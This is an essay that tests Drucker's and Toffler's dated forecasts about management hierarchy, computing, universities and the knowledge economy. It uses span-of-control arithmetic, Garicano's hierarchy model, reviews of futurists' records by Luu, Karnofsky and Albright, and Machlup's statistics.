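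Without the layers of managers who relayed information, knowledge is held mainly by operational specialists at the bottom of the company. Headquarters needs fewer people to advise and coordinate. Departments still train specialists and maintain standards, but most of the work happens in teams that draw on several departments. Drucker saw this beginning in pharmaceuticals, telecommunications and papermaking, where researchers, engineers and marketers had started working together on a product from the outset instead of passing it from one department to the next.

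Such a company cannot run on orders, because the people at the top do not know enough to give them. Drucker would instead give the company and each specialist a few clear objectives and regular feedback on results. Specialists must also ask who depends on them for information and on whom they depend, and in both cases the most important people will be colleagues. According to *The Daily Drucker*, traditional organisations rest on "command authority" and information-based ones on responsibility.

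An organisation can easily do without a manager who only relays messages, but few managers do only that. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, sort economists' explanations of hierarchy into three groups. In the first, managers solve problems that their subordinates cannot. In the second, they process more information than one person at the top could handle. In the third, they monitor employees, and the ranks above give employees a promotion to work for. Drucker's relay argument is closest to the second, but it leaves out the processing. When a manager condenses ten reports into one page, the boss has less to read than if a computer network delivered all ten.

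In 1967 Drucker complained that computers were burying managers in paper, and he advised managers to decide what information they needed and refuse to look at anything else. He also knew that layers of management do more than carry messages. He listed four problems that the new organisation would face: how to reward specialists, how to give them a common view of the business, how to manage task forces, and where to find top managers once there were few middle-management jobs to test them in. The old layers had handled most of these. General Electric had tried to solve the first problem in the 1950s with a separate career ladder for specialists, but they still regarded promotion into management as the only promotion that counted.

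Drucker had also seen a similar forecast fail. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, he recalled that experts in the early 1950s had expected middle management to disappear by 1980, leaving decisions to computers or top executives. Instead, it boomed for twenty years. Drucker's own forecast moves decisions down to specialists rather than up to top executives, but the boom is also a problem for him because the number of middle managers grew while computers improved enormously. He could reply that companies had used computers for data and not yet for information. That reply would excuse almost any delay, but his forecast can still be tested because he gave a date.

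### The hospital, the orchestra and British India

Since few businesses worked this way in 1988, Drucker looked for examples elsewhere. A 400-bed hospital had several hundred physicians and 1,200 to 1,500 other medical staff, in about 60 specialties. The head of each specialty was a working specialist who reported directly to the top, and teams formed around individual patients.

The hospital is Drucker's best example, because its staff know things that its administrators do not. But much of a hospital's coordination comes from outside. The surgeon and the anaesthetist learned what to expect of each other during their training, before they met. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg had made this point in 1979, when he described hospitals as organisations that rely on standardised skills. A company developing a new product cannot rely on such training, because no school has taught its staff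 how to make that product. Many doctors in American hospitals were also independent practitioners with the right to admit patients, so the hospital did not have to fit them into a chain of command.

Drucker compared the information-based organisation to an orchestra, in which a few hundred musicians may play under one conductor with no vice-presidents in between. The conductor probably could not play the French horn but can still direct the horn player, because everyone has the same score. Drucker conceded that a business has no score "except the score it writes as it plays", but he argued that goals and feedback could take its place. A sales target is a much poorer guide than a score, though, because it specifies the result management wants but not how to achieve it.

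Drucker considered British India the best example of an information-based organisation. By his account, a civil service of never more than 1,000 members governed the subcontinent for two centuries with no middle management. Each district officer wrote a full monthly report on four main tasks, comparing what he had expected with what had happened and saying what he would do next. The political secretary of the province, who had at least 100 people reporting to him, replied in detail. For the first hundred years there was no telegraph or railway.

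Drucker makes the British administration of India sound flatter than it was. British India had roughly 250 districts, so nine provincial secretaries would have had fewer than thirty district officers each. His figure of 100 seems to come from dividing the whole service by nine. From 1829 many provinces also had commissioners, who each supervised several districts and ranked between the district officers and the provincial government. The thousand men were only the top of the hierarchy, and a vast number of Indian clerks, policemen and revenue officials worked under them.

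Drucker conceded another weakness. As the government added services for forestry, irrigation, roads and public health, it organised them separately from the district officers, who lost touch with much of what mattered in their districts. "A business simply cannot function this way," he wrote. The three examples show that specialists can work under few managers when they share a diagnosis, a score or a short list of fixed duties. But most businesses have to keep changing what they do, and much of a manager's job is to decide on those changes and coordinate them across departments.

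### The forecast of 1988

Drucker opened his article, published in the first issue of 1988, by forecasting that within twenty years a typical large business would have "fewer than half the levels of management" of its 1988 counterpart and no more than a third as many managers. That puts the deadline at the beginning of 2008. Drucker did not define a large business or a manager, or name a country. The comparison also makes sense only between companies of similar size, because a company that sells half its divisions loses managers without becoming flatter.

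Simple arithmetic shows how much Drucker was asking for. Suppose a company has 10,000 front-line staff and every manager has s direct reports, a number known as the span of control. The company needs 10,000/s managers in the first layer, 10,000/s² in the next, and so on up to a single chief executive. It therefore has about log(10,000)/log(s) layers of management and about 10,000/(s − 1) managers in total.

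| Span of control | Layers of management | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 2,500 |
| 13 | 3.6 (63% of the original) | 833 (a third) |
| 25 | 2.9 (half) | 417 (a sixth) |

The forecast about layers is much more demanding than the forecast about managers. If the company starts with a span of control of 5, raising it to 13 cuts the number of managers to a third but leaves about 63% of the layers. Halving the layers requires a span of 25, which leaves only a sixth of the managers.

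The same holds for other starting points. If the original span is s, halving the layers means squaring the span, which leaves 1/(s + 1) of the managers. That is less than a third whenever s is above two. If spans are even, then, any company that met Drucker's target for layers would automatically meet his target for managers.

Spans vary within real companies, and the defence contractor's must have varied widely. If a company with 100,000 front-line staff had 14 layers and the same span throughout, that span would be 2.3 and the company would have nearly 80,000 managers. No company looks like that. The contractor probably had some long, thin chains in which one manager reported to another and few other people were involved. Those chains are the places to look for relays, but removing the relays shortens a chain without cutting many people.

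Even this example falls short of the forecast. Removing 6 of 14 layers leaves 8, or 57%. To end up with fewer than half, the contractor would have had to remove at least 8.

The target of cutting managers by two-thirds raises a different difficulty. In the company with a span of 5, about 2,000 of the 2,500 managers are in the first layer, so getting down to 833 would mean losing more than half of them even if every manager above them disappeared. First-line managers are not relays in Drucker's sense, because they deal directly with the people doing the work. The relay argument might explain a loss of layers, but the cut in managers also requires front-line staff who need much less supervision.

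### Garicano's model of hierarchy

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model that explains what limits the span of control. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) give a compact version in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*. In the model, work consists of solving problems, some common and some rare, and learning to solve each kind takes time and money.

A worker on their own should learn to solve the common problems and stop when the next kind comes up too seldom to justify the effort of learning it. The rarer problems then go unsolved. In a team, workers can take them to a manager who has learned to solve them. This takes less effort than teaching everyone everything, because one manager's knowledge of a rare problem serves many workers. If the manager does not know the answer either, the question goes up another layer.

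Workers handle the common problems and managers the exceptions because the reverse would waste time. If a worker and a manager swapped equal amounts of knowledge, so that the worker could solve some rare problems and the manager some common ones, their total learning would be the same, but the worker would have to ask for help more often.

The manager's time then sets the span. Let u be the share of problems that workers cannot solve, and h the time the manager spends on each question, as a fraction of the time between one worker's problems. A manager with n workers is fully occupied when n × h × u = 1, so the span is 1/(h × u). Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and cannot solve a fifth of them (u = 0.2), and each question takes a tenth of the manager's day (h = 0.1). The span is then 50, because fifty workers bring ten questions a day, which take up all of the manager's time.

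Spans higher up depend on how many questions the managers below can answer. With 10,000 workers, the company in this example needs 200 first-line managers. If these managers can't solve a twentieth of all problems either, 500 questions a day reach the second layer. Each takes a tenth of a day to answer, so the second layer needs 50 managers, one for every four first-line managers. A company can therefore have very wide spans at the bottom and narrow ones above. The arithmetic that uses a single span for every layer does not allow for this.

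Unlike the managers Drucker describes as relays, Garicano's managers supply answers, so a company cannot simply remove them when it buys a computer. If it removes some, either the workers must learn more or the remaining managers must answer faster.

### Two kinds of cheaper information

Computers can help in both ways, which Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) distinguish in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. A database or design program makes knowledge easier to acquire, so workers can solve more problems themselves and u falls. Email or a company network makes it easier to ask for help, so h falls. Because they can get help more easily, workers then have less reason to learn to solve rare problems, and u rises.

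The changes in u below are invented, to show the direction of each effect.

| | Manager's time per question (h) | Share of problems passed up (u) | Span | Share workers solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 80% |
| Cheaper communication | 0.05 | 0.3 | 67 | 70% |
| Cheaper access to knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% |

Both changes widen the span of control here, so both companies would look flatter on an organisation chart, even though workers decide more than before in one company and less in the other.

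Cheaper communication does not necessarily widen the span. If u had risen to 0.4 in the second row, the span would have stayed at 50. Garicano's original version predicts a wider span, but in the simpler version that Bloom and colleagues use, the span can widen or narrow. For example, if the frequency of problems falls off exponentially, u is always proportional to the frequency of the next problem a worker might learn. Workers stop learning when the cost of learning that problem equals the cost of the manager's time it would save, which is proportional to h × u. If learning costs and pay stay the same, so does h × u. Halving the time per question then doubles the number of questions, and the span does not change.

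Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with ambassadors and nurses. An ambassador a century ago could decide questions of war and peace, because asking the government at home took too long. Cheap communication made the job closer to a spokesman's. A nurse with good diagnostic information, by contrast, can now treat many complaints that used to need a doctor.

Drucker's district officers were much more like the old ambassadors, with wide discretion partly because their nearest superior was days away. His favourite case suggests that slow communication kept decisions local, and that a telephone in every district would have moved some of those decisions to the provincial capital. He needed it to show that computers would have the opposite effect.

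Drucker missed this because he used one word, "information", for both kinds of change. The spreadsheet that turns six investment analyses into an afternoon's work makes knowledge easier to acquire, which should move decisions down in the model, as he predicted. Replacing relays with a computer network makes communication easier, which should move decisions up. Easier communication may not even reduce the number of layers. Ewens and Giroud note that difficult communication makes hierarchies with many layers less attractive, so easier communication can make an extra layer of experts worth having. Both Drucker and the 1950s forecasters who expected top executives to take all the decisions identified a real effect. Which of them computers would bear out depends on whether acquiring knowledge becomes easier faster than communicating does.

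Drucker has a good reply to part of this. Garicano's model ranks people by how rare the problems they can solve are, and questions go upwards. In Drucker's company, questions mostly go sideways, from a chemist to a pharmacologist, and neither knows more than the other in general. The model allows for this case. Bloom and colleagues point out that expertise is organised horizontally when it is easy to match a problem with someone who can solve it, as when people with an electrical problem call an electrician. A hierarchy is useful when workers know that they are stuck but do not know who could help.

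This explains why the hospital suits Drucker's theory better than most companies do. Once a patient has a diagnosis, everyone knows which specialist is responsible. When a company's sales fall, the cause may be the price, the product or the sales staff, and no specialist knows that the problem is theirs to solve until somebody works out which it is.

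## Scoring the dated predictions

In 1994 Toffler and three co-authors wrote that the Third Wave "spells the death" of the bureaucratic organisation. Elon University keeps the passage in its database of predictions, but nobody can mark it right or wrong because the four writers set no deadline and did not say how much surviving bureaucracy would prove them wrong.

### From prose to a claim

Scoring a forecast requires rewriting it as a claim with an event, a date, a threshold and a judge. In 1967, for example, Drucker thought that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as it then was to own a steam-generating plant. The event is owning a computer, the date is December 1987, and the threshold is the share of large companies that had steam plants in 1967. Drucker did not give that share, but a judge could score the forecast without it because nearly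 every large company had computers by 1987.

The scores for other forecasts depend much more on the judge. Edwards (about 2000), in *Welcome to the Future*, graded nine old sets of predictions and gave John Naisbitt's bestseller *Megatrends* (1982) 60%. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, thought almost all of *Megatrends* was too vague to score, and the one concrete prediction he found was wrong.

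Forecasters also look better when people remember only their successes. As Luu points out, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has twenty hits to boast about. The Tofflers' website credited them with foretelling the break-up of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany, but nobody can tell how impressive that is without a count of everything else they foretold. Even a percentage of correct predictions leaves out whatever the forecaster never mentioned. Erasmatazz's *Future Shock* (2025), a reader's review, criticizes Toffler's chapter on future science for omitting personal computers, the internet and cheap solar power, none of which would lower his score.

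Some predictions get the outcome right but the mechanism wrong. In 1998 the business writer Patrick Dixon predicted that people working at home would back up their files online because floppy disks were too small. They do back up online, but portable disks with more capacity were already on sale when he wrote. Luu marked the prediction correct anyway. Edwards was more generous still, and credited H. G. Wells with predicting the atomic bomb for a "Permanent Death Gas" that ruined the land for miles around. Scoring only the outcome is a reasonable way to find out whether a forecaster saw what was coming, but a bad way to test Toffler and Drucker, who offered theories of why things would change.

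### Luu's review

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of notable futurists so that he could not pick people who suited his conclusion, and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. He graded the predictions as written and counted near misses as misses. He left out statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whether or not it does.

Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Dixon 10%. Nobody else on the list had made enough clear predictions for a meaningful percentage. Because everyone did badly, Luu added some better forecasters from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge, at about 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of the bets he reported. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, while bad ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. He admits that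 choosing the good ones himself could bias the comparison. Caplan's record also owes a lot to betting against other people's wild claims, which often wins bets but seldom yields a forecast of anything new.

Luu found Toffler mostly too vague to score and so gave him no percentage. Where Toffler was specific, Luu thought he tended to call a trend important "right when it was about to stop".

Luu's verdict on Toffler rests on less than half of one book, *Future Shock*. He gave up during the ninth of its twenty chapters because they all seemed alike to him, so he missed the three chapters on the growing variety of products, subcultures and ways of life, which come closest in the book to demassification. He did not score *The Third Wave*, so his review is not evidence for or against Toffler's 1980 forecasts of the electronic cottage, customised production and the breakup of mass media.

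### Luu's examples against the book

Luu reports that Toffler cited a population doubling time of eleven years, but in *Future Shock* Toffler expected only the world's urban population to double that fast. Two researchers in The Hague had told him it was growing at 6.5% a year. Total population was growing at about 2%, fast enough to double in 35 years. Toffler's urban figure was still badly wrong. On the United Nations' later estimates, urban population grew by less than 3% a year in the 1960s and took nearly thirty years from 1970 to double. Cities as a whole had never been growing as fast as Toffler thought, so his error was not a matter of a trend stopping just after he named it.

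Luu's charge fits economic growth much better. Output in the rich countries grew by 4.5 to 5% a year from 1960 to 1968. Toffler inferred that it would double about every fifteen years, and added that doubling times were shrinking. He told readers to expect perhaps five doublings in a lifetime, or thirty-two times as much output in old age as at birth. Growth slowed sharply three years after the book came out. By 1985 the American economy had grown by about 60% instead of doubling, and it is now roughly four and a half times its 1970 size. Doubling every fifteen years would have made it nearly thirteen times as large.

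Luu writes that Toffler expected adhocracies to replace bureaucracies between 1995 and 2020, but bureaucracy persisted past 2020. The dates come from the social psychologist Warren Bennis, whom Toffler quotes as saying that people would take part in the end of bureaucracy "in the next twenty-five to fifty years". Toffler found Bennis's case convincing, so he is partly responsible for the date, though he also wrote that the last hierarchy would take a long time to disappear.

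Toffler's mistake about bureaucracy was also the opposite of the one Luu describes. He mocked people for naively assuming that the bureaucracy around them would grow, but bureaucracy continued. He did extrapolate growth, which then slowed.

Luu unfairly says that Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean "long before the arrival of A.D. 2000". Toffler applied those words only to the "first wave" of the move into the sea, and said that settlers and underwater cities "may well" follow. Whether the first wave arrived on time depends on what it includes. Offshore oil was a huge industry by 2000. Fish farms now produce more fish and shellfish than the world's fishing fleets catch, although most of that comes from fresh water. Toffler also quoted the oceanographer F. N. Spiess, who expected people to move into the sea within fifty years, partly for living space. That deadline passed around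 2020, when the only people living there were a few researchers on short stays.

Toffler thought precise control of the weather might still be a long way off, although Luu has him predicting weather control from the 1970s. The mid-1970s date comes from the atmospheric scientist Walter Orr Roberts, who was talking about observing the whole globe by satellite to forecast storms better, and that happened roughly on schedule. Toffler did repeat a NASA official's claim that the United States would soon be able to launch giant mirrors to light up the night.

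Luu's review omits one of the more accurate dated forecasts in the same chapter. The biologist E. S. E. Hafez thought that within ten to fifteen years a woman would be able to buy a frozen embryo and have a doctor implant it. The first baby from a frozen embryo was born in Australia in 1984, within that period. Hafez also expected the seller to guarantee that the child would be free of genetic defects and to tell the buyer its eye colour and probable IQ, which no clinic could do then.

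Almost every date in these passages came from a scientist whom Toffler interviewed or quoted. Scoring the dates therefore tests how optimistic laboratory scientists were in the late 1960s, and how well Toffler chose whom to believe, more than it tests his theory that change was accelerating.

### Is *Future Shock* a forecast at all?

Edwards did not grade *Future Shock* because, he said, it is "a work of sociology" and carefully avoids bald predictions. His verdict on Toffler was nearly the opposite of Luu's. He thought Toffler had an uncanny talent for spotting social trends that would dominate life 25 years later, such as temporary work, divorce, subcultures and information overload.

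Edwards and Luu looked at different parts of the book. Luu's best evidence comes from growth curves and Edwards's from social habits. Edwards is too generous to Toffler, though. The American divorce rate rose steeply after 1970 but peaked around 1981 and has fallen since, and temporary-help agencies still supply only about 2% of American jobs. "Information overload" is hard to score because Toffler thought people already suffered from it.

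Toffler would have agreed with Edwards about the genre. In the introduction to *Future Shock*, he says that no serious futurist deals in predictions, hedges the word "will" as he later did in *The Third Wave*, and warns readers to take his dates with "a grain of judgment". Those caveats are fair. It is less fair to say, as he also does, that if some facts in the book are already out of date, this helps confirm its thesis about rapid change, because he is then counting his own errors as evidence that he is right.

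Most of *Future Shock* seems best treated as sociology. Its main claim is that too much change in too short a time makes people ill, which researchers can test without waiting for the future. But a writer who takes credit for forecasts that came true cannot excuse the others by calling the book sociology. It makes sense to score the few dated claims without turning the results into a percentage for the whole book.

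### Drucker's computers

Drucker's computing forecasts are easier to judge because they are his own and two of them give dates. In the December 1967 essay, he said that an hour of computer time cost at least several hundred dollars, and that he had seen figures putting it at about a dollar "in 1973 or so". He added that the price might not fall that steeply. His own forecast, which proved correct, was that information would become very much cheaper within ten years.

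The dollar figure was wrong for the machines he had in mind. A fall from $300 to $1 in six years is about 60% a year. Economists who later adjusted computer prices for performance found declines nearer 20% a year. At that rate, an hour's worth of 1967 computing would still have cost about $80 in 1973. A large mainframe in 1973 still rented for tens of thousands of dollars a month, or hundreds of dollars per working hour. But a laboratory could buy a small minicomputer, which did far less work, for less than $10,000. Spread over five years of office hours, that is under a dollar an hour before staff and upkeep. The phrase "an hour of computer time" is loose enough that it could include such a machine.

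The forecast about ownership was more confident. Drucker called it "reasonably predictable" that computers would become a public utility, and that only institutions with extraordinary needs would have their own. His example was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he compared to a steel mill with its own generators. He expected most other universities to connect to time-sharing systems. By 1987 large companies had mainframes in their data centres, minicomputers in their departments and personal computers on their desks, and the time-sharing business was shrinking.

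Drucker's forecasts of cheap computing and shared computers conflicted, because companies had less reason to share computers as they became cheaper. At a dollar an hour, an idle computer would have cost less than an idle employee on the American minimum wage, which was $1.60 an hour in 1973. Electricity was a poor comparison because a big power station kept its cost advantage over a small generator, while the microprocessor made small computers the cheaper way to do many jobs.

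Cloud computing makes Drucker's forecast look better than it did in 1987. Amazon began renting out storage and processing in 2006, and most large companies now rent at least some of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This is partly because, as Drucker argued, a central supplier can pool the demand of many customers. But the shift came about twenty years late, and his original claim is still false, because large companies own thousands of laptops and many have kept their own data centres. A company that sold its computers in the 1970s on Drucker's advice would have regretted it for decades. He shares credit for the idea of a computer utility with many others, but he deserves no credit for the date.

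Drucker's best-known domestic example was a claim about existing technology, not strictly a forecast. He wrote that the technology already existed for the retailer Sears, Roebuck to sell a device, priced like a television, that people could plug in at home to look up whatever a pupil or student needed to know. This is doubtful for 1967, because although a terminal and a telephone line could have reached a computer, no computer held the contents of a school library. Sears eventually sold something similar. Prodigy, an online service it set up with IBM, opened in 1988 and included an encyclopedia, but customers needed a home computer to use it. Access on the scale Drucker described came with the web.

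A less famous assumption in the essay proved more accurate. Drucker thought customers would not be content just to have a computer, and that more and more money would go into software, programs and terminals. He set no threshold, but the growth of the software industry clearly confirmed his expectation.

### The campus forecast

Thirty years after that essay, Drucker made a much bolder forecast. "Thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics," he told *Forbes* in an interview dated 10 March 1997. "Universities won't survive." The quotation is genuine. PJ Media (2017) reprinted a check that traced it to the magazine and put the deadline in 2027, and Duderstadt quoted it in *Transforming the University to Serve the Digital Age* within months of the interview's publication.

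A longer extract posted online at the time, under the heading *DRUCKER SAYS "UNIVERSITIES WON'T SURVIVE"*, gives Drucker's reasons. He argued that the cost of higher education had risen as fast as the cost of health care, with no visible improvement in teaching, while colleges were starting to deliver lectures by satellite and two-way video "at a fraction of the cost". The flurry of e-mail that followed on his own campus amused Duderstadt, a former president of the University of Michigan. By 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Every university has e-learning in its future*, the forecast had rattled a few college presidents but left most unmoved.

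Drucker's forecast that the big campuses would not survive has almost certainly failed, with three months left before its deadline. American colleges enrolled about 14.5 million students in 1997 and enrol around 19 million now. Some small colleges have closed, but the big campuses have mostly grown. *The New Republic* observed in 2011 that the big universities were larger and richer than at almost any time before. When PJ Media reposted that check six years later, its blogger nevertheless thought universities were collapsing faster than Drucker had predicted.

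Drucker's premises were sound. Tuition kept rising for most of the period, video became almost free, and about half of American students now take at least one course online. But he was wrong to conclude that cheap lectures would empty the campuses. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic forced nearly every university to teach by video, and students went back when the buildings reopened. Evidently they were paying for more than lectures, including a degree that employers recognise and the company of other students.

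### The results

| Claim | Source | Due date | Outcome | Remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World urban population doubles in eleven years | Toffler, 1970, citing researchers in The Hague | 1981 | Wrong; it took nearly thirty years | None |
| Output of rich countries doubles in about fifteen years, then faster | Toffler, 1970 | 1985 | Wrong; growth slowed after 1973 | None |
| Bureaucracy ends | Toffler, 1970, quoting Bennis | 1995–2020 | Wrong | How far Toffler adopted the date |
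| "First wave" moves into the sea | Toffler, 1970 | Well before 2000 | Partly right | Whether oil rigs and fish farms count |
| Women can buy frozen embryos | Toffler, 1970, quoting Hafez | 1980–85 | Half right; first birth in 1984 | Whether the guarantees were essential |
| Computer time costs about $1 an hour | Drucker, 1967, repeating others' figures | About 1973 | Wrong for mainframes | Which computer he meant |
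| Few large companies own a computer | Drucker, 1967 | 1987 | Wrong | Whether the cloud earns late credit |
| Home appliance gives access to school information | Drucker, 1967 | None | Arrived with the web | Whether it was a forecast |
| Big university campuses become relics | Drucker, 1997 | March 2027 | Almost certainly wrong | None likely |
| Knowledge industries produce half of American output | Drucker, 1969 | Late 1970s | Too high on Machlup's definition | What counts as knowledge |
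| Large firms have under half the management layers and a third of the managers | Drucker, 1988 | 2008 | Wrong on the figures | How much firms flattened, and why |
| The home becomes a main place of paid work | Toffler, 1980 | No firm date | Common only since 2020 | Whether cheap communication was the cause |
| Computers make no decisions | Drucker, 1967 | None | Software now makes many | What counts as a decision |

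Neither man scores well on dated predictions. Drucker was right that information would become much cheaper within ten years, but he missed his more exact targets for 1987 and 2008 and will almost certainly miss the one for 2027. The best dated claims under Toffler's name are partial successes. But these samples are small and skewed. The forecasts that later looked wisest were usually the vaguest, so a table of dated claims leaves out the general ones that made both men's reputations.

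### What a normal record looks like

A poor record is hard to interpret without knowing how other forecasters did. The best-known comparison is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported how eight experts had independently judged all 100 forecasts. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that each expert scored the forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

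About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four best-rated forecasts all involved electronics or lasers, including the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging. The experts agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

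Albright's pass mark is stricter than it looks. If six experts thought a good prediction had come true and gave it a 2, while two thought it had not happened yet and gave it a 3, the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail.

Kahn and Wiener had claimed far more than 45%, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. It is not quite clear what they meant by agreeing, but they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds from five to one against to five to one on. Five to one on is a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser reasons that they must have thought the items on the first list more likely than that. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He is more cautious about whether 45% is a bad score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were.

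### Karnofsky against Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took a milder view of the same result. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he accepts that forecasters were too sure of themselves but rejects the complaint that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

For his main evidence, Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and sorted the predictions into correct, incorrect, and a third group for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Karnofsky left the third group out of his percentages.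 The final column below counts it as wrong.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate if the third group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu's main complaint is that Karnofsky rounds up at every step, for example on near misses. The table shows that near misses cannot explain much of the disagreement, since even on the harshest count the three writers score several times as high as Luu's futurists.

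Part of the remaining gap comes from what the graders accepted as a prediction. Arb marked as right a passage that only asked a series of questions about computers in professional sport, and another about what "may well" happen. Luu would have scored neither. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, which makes it hard to say that they came true on time. Arb and Luu also graded mostly different people. The only one they both discuss is Kurzweil, who had promised unusually fast progress.

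Karnofsky and Luu disagree even about how to score Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Karnofsky relied on volunteers who had rated the predictions on a five-point scale, and he reported that 52% were flatly false. Luu objected that the study had pooled all the ratings, although some volunteers had skipped many questions. Pooled that way, 12% of the ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions rounded to "true". His objection to the pooling is sound, but his alternative is also harsh. The scale starts at 1 for "true", so an average can round to 1 only if the raters nearly all agree, and one sceptic can keep a prediction that most people accept from being scored as true.

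Karnofsky wanted to show that long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence deserve attention, and Luu suspected that this led him to grade generously. On the older forecasts, the two are largely answering different questions. A 40% hit rate is respectable for someone looking for ideas worth investigating, but too low to help a company decide whether to sell its computers.

The difficulty of the predictions matters more than the overall success rate. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants. Arb's scorers rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no existing trend behind it. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, again excluding unclear cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. So some people can predict surprisingly far ahead, but both men wrote with confidence,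 and a reader in the 1960s had no scored record to tell them apart by.

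## National statistics on the size of the knowledge economy

In *The Age of Discontinuity*, Drucker wrote that knowledge industries, which produce or distribute ideas and information, had accounted for a quarter of American national product in 1955 and a third in 1965. He predicted that they would account for half in the late 1970s. Economists kept measuring the same industries after the book came out, so this forecast is easier to check than most.

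### What Machlup counted

Drucker took his evidence from Machlup, who had to work out how to measure knowledge because national accounts have no entry for it and much of it is never sold. In *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States*, Machlup (1962) added up what American government, businesses and consumers spent in 1958 on producing knowledge and passing it on.

| Group | Spending in 1958 ($ billion) | Share of total |
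|---|---|---|
| Education | 60.2 | 44.1% |
| Research and development | 11.0 | 8.1% |
| Media of communication | 38.4 | 28.1% |
| Information machines | 8.9 | 6.5% |
| Information services | 18.0 | 13.2% |
| Total | 136.4 | 100% |

These groups were broad. The media included advertising, stationery and the post office, and the machines included typewriters. The full list of branches, which Godin reproduces, also has musical instruments, spectator sports and insurance agents.

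Machlup's total for education, the largest group, includes $20.7 billion in wages that high-school and college students could have earned. He counted these wages because he considered a student's time a cost of schooling. Official statistics leave them out of gross national product (GNP), so to make a fair comparison he added them and other missing items to GNP and removed some government spending that he regarded as a cost. This raised GNP from $442 billion to $478 billion, and knowledge made up "almost 29 per cent" of the adjusted figure.

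Strictly speaking, this isn't a share of GNP. GNP counts only final products, because the price of a loaf already includes the flour the baker bought. A fifth of Machlup's total consisted of intermediate products, such as the telephone calls and legal advice that companies buy to make something else. Final knowledge products alone came to $109.2 billion, or 23% of adjusted GNP. Removing students' lost wages from both figures lowers the share to 19%. Machlup wrote that striking out questionable items would make little difference, which is true of typewriters but not of intermediate products or students' lost wages.

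### Drucker's extrapolation

Machlup also found that spending on knowledge grew by 10.6% a year between 1947 and 1958, while GNP grew by 5.9%. Over the last four of those years, the rates were 8.8% and 5.1%. If either pair of rates had continued, spending on knowledge would have reached half of GNP by the early or middle 1970s.

Drucker allowed a few more years, but he seems to have reasoned in the same way. His forecast, the most exact in a book about why extrapolation misleads, looks like an extrapolation. A share that rises from a quarter to a third in ten years grows by 2.9% a year. At that rate, it goes from a third in 1965 to half in 1979.

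Machlup warned against using his figures to project recent growth rates forward. He said that an increase over three or four years might turn out to be "only a short-lived upsurge", and that new industries always begin with enormous growth rates. Television broadcasting, for example, had grown by 77% a year since 1947, when it hardly existed.

### The follow-up

Machlup planned a ten-volume update of his study but died in 1983, after finishing the third. Rubin, Huber and Taylor completed the statistical part in *The knowledge industry in the United States* (1986), keeping his definitions as closely as they could. Cosma Shalizi, now a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, summarised their results on his personal website, Notebooks, in *Fritz Machlup, the "Knowledge Industry," and Alvin Toffler* (1996).

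| Knowledge industries as a share of GNP | 1958 | 1963 | 1967 | 1972 | 1977 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each year's own prices (current dollars) | 28.6% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 33.9% | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| At 1972 prices (constant dollars) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 36.1% | 33.9% | 34.7% | 36.5% |

Drucker was right about the knowledge economy's share at the time he wrote, but it then almost stopped rising. To go from 28.6% to 50% in twenty years, the share would have had to grow by 2.8% a year. It grew by 0.8% a year between 1958 and 1980, and at that rate it would have reached 50% in about 2026.

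Even that date is generous, because the share rose by 1.7% a year up to 1967 and by only 0.2% a year afterwards. At the later rate, it would reach half in the 2140s. Luu complained that Toffler called trends important just as they were about to stop, but that criticism fits this forecast of Drucker's better than it fits most of Toffler's.

Part of the slowdown was probably demographic. Education made up almost half of Machlup's total, and the baby boomers were filling American schools when he and Drucker wrote. School enrolment peaked around 1971 and then fell. Research spending also shrank as a share of American output between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s.

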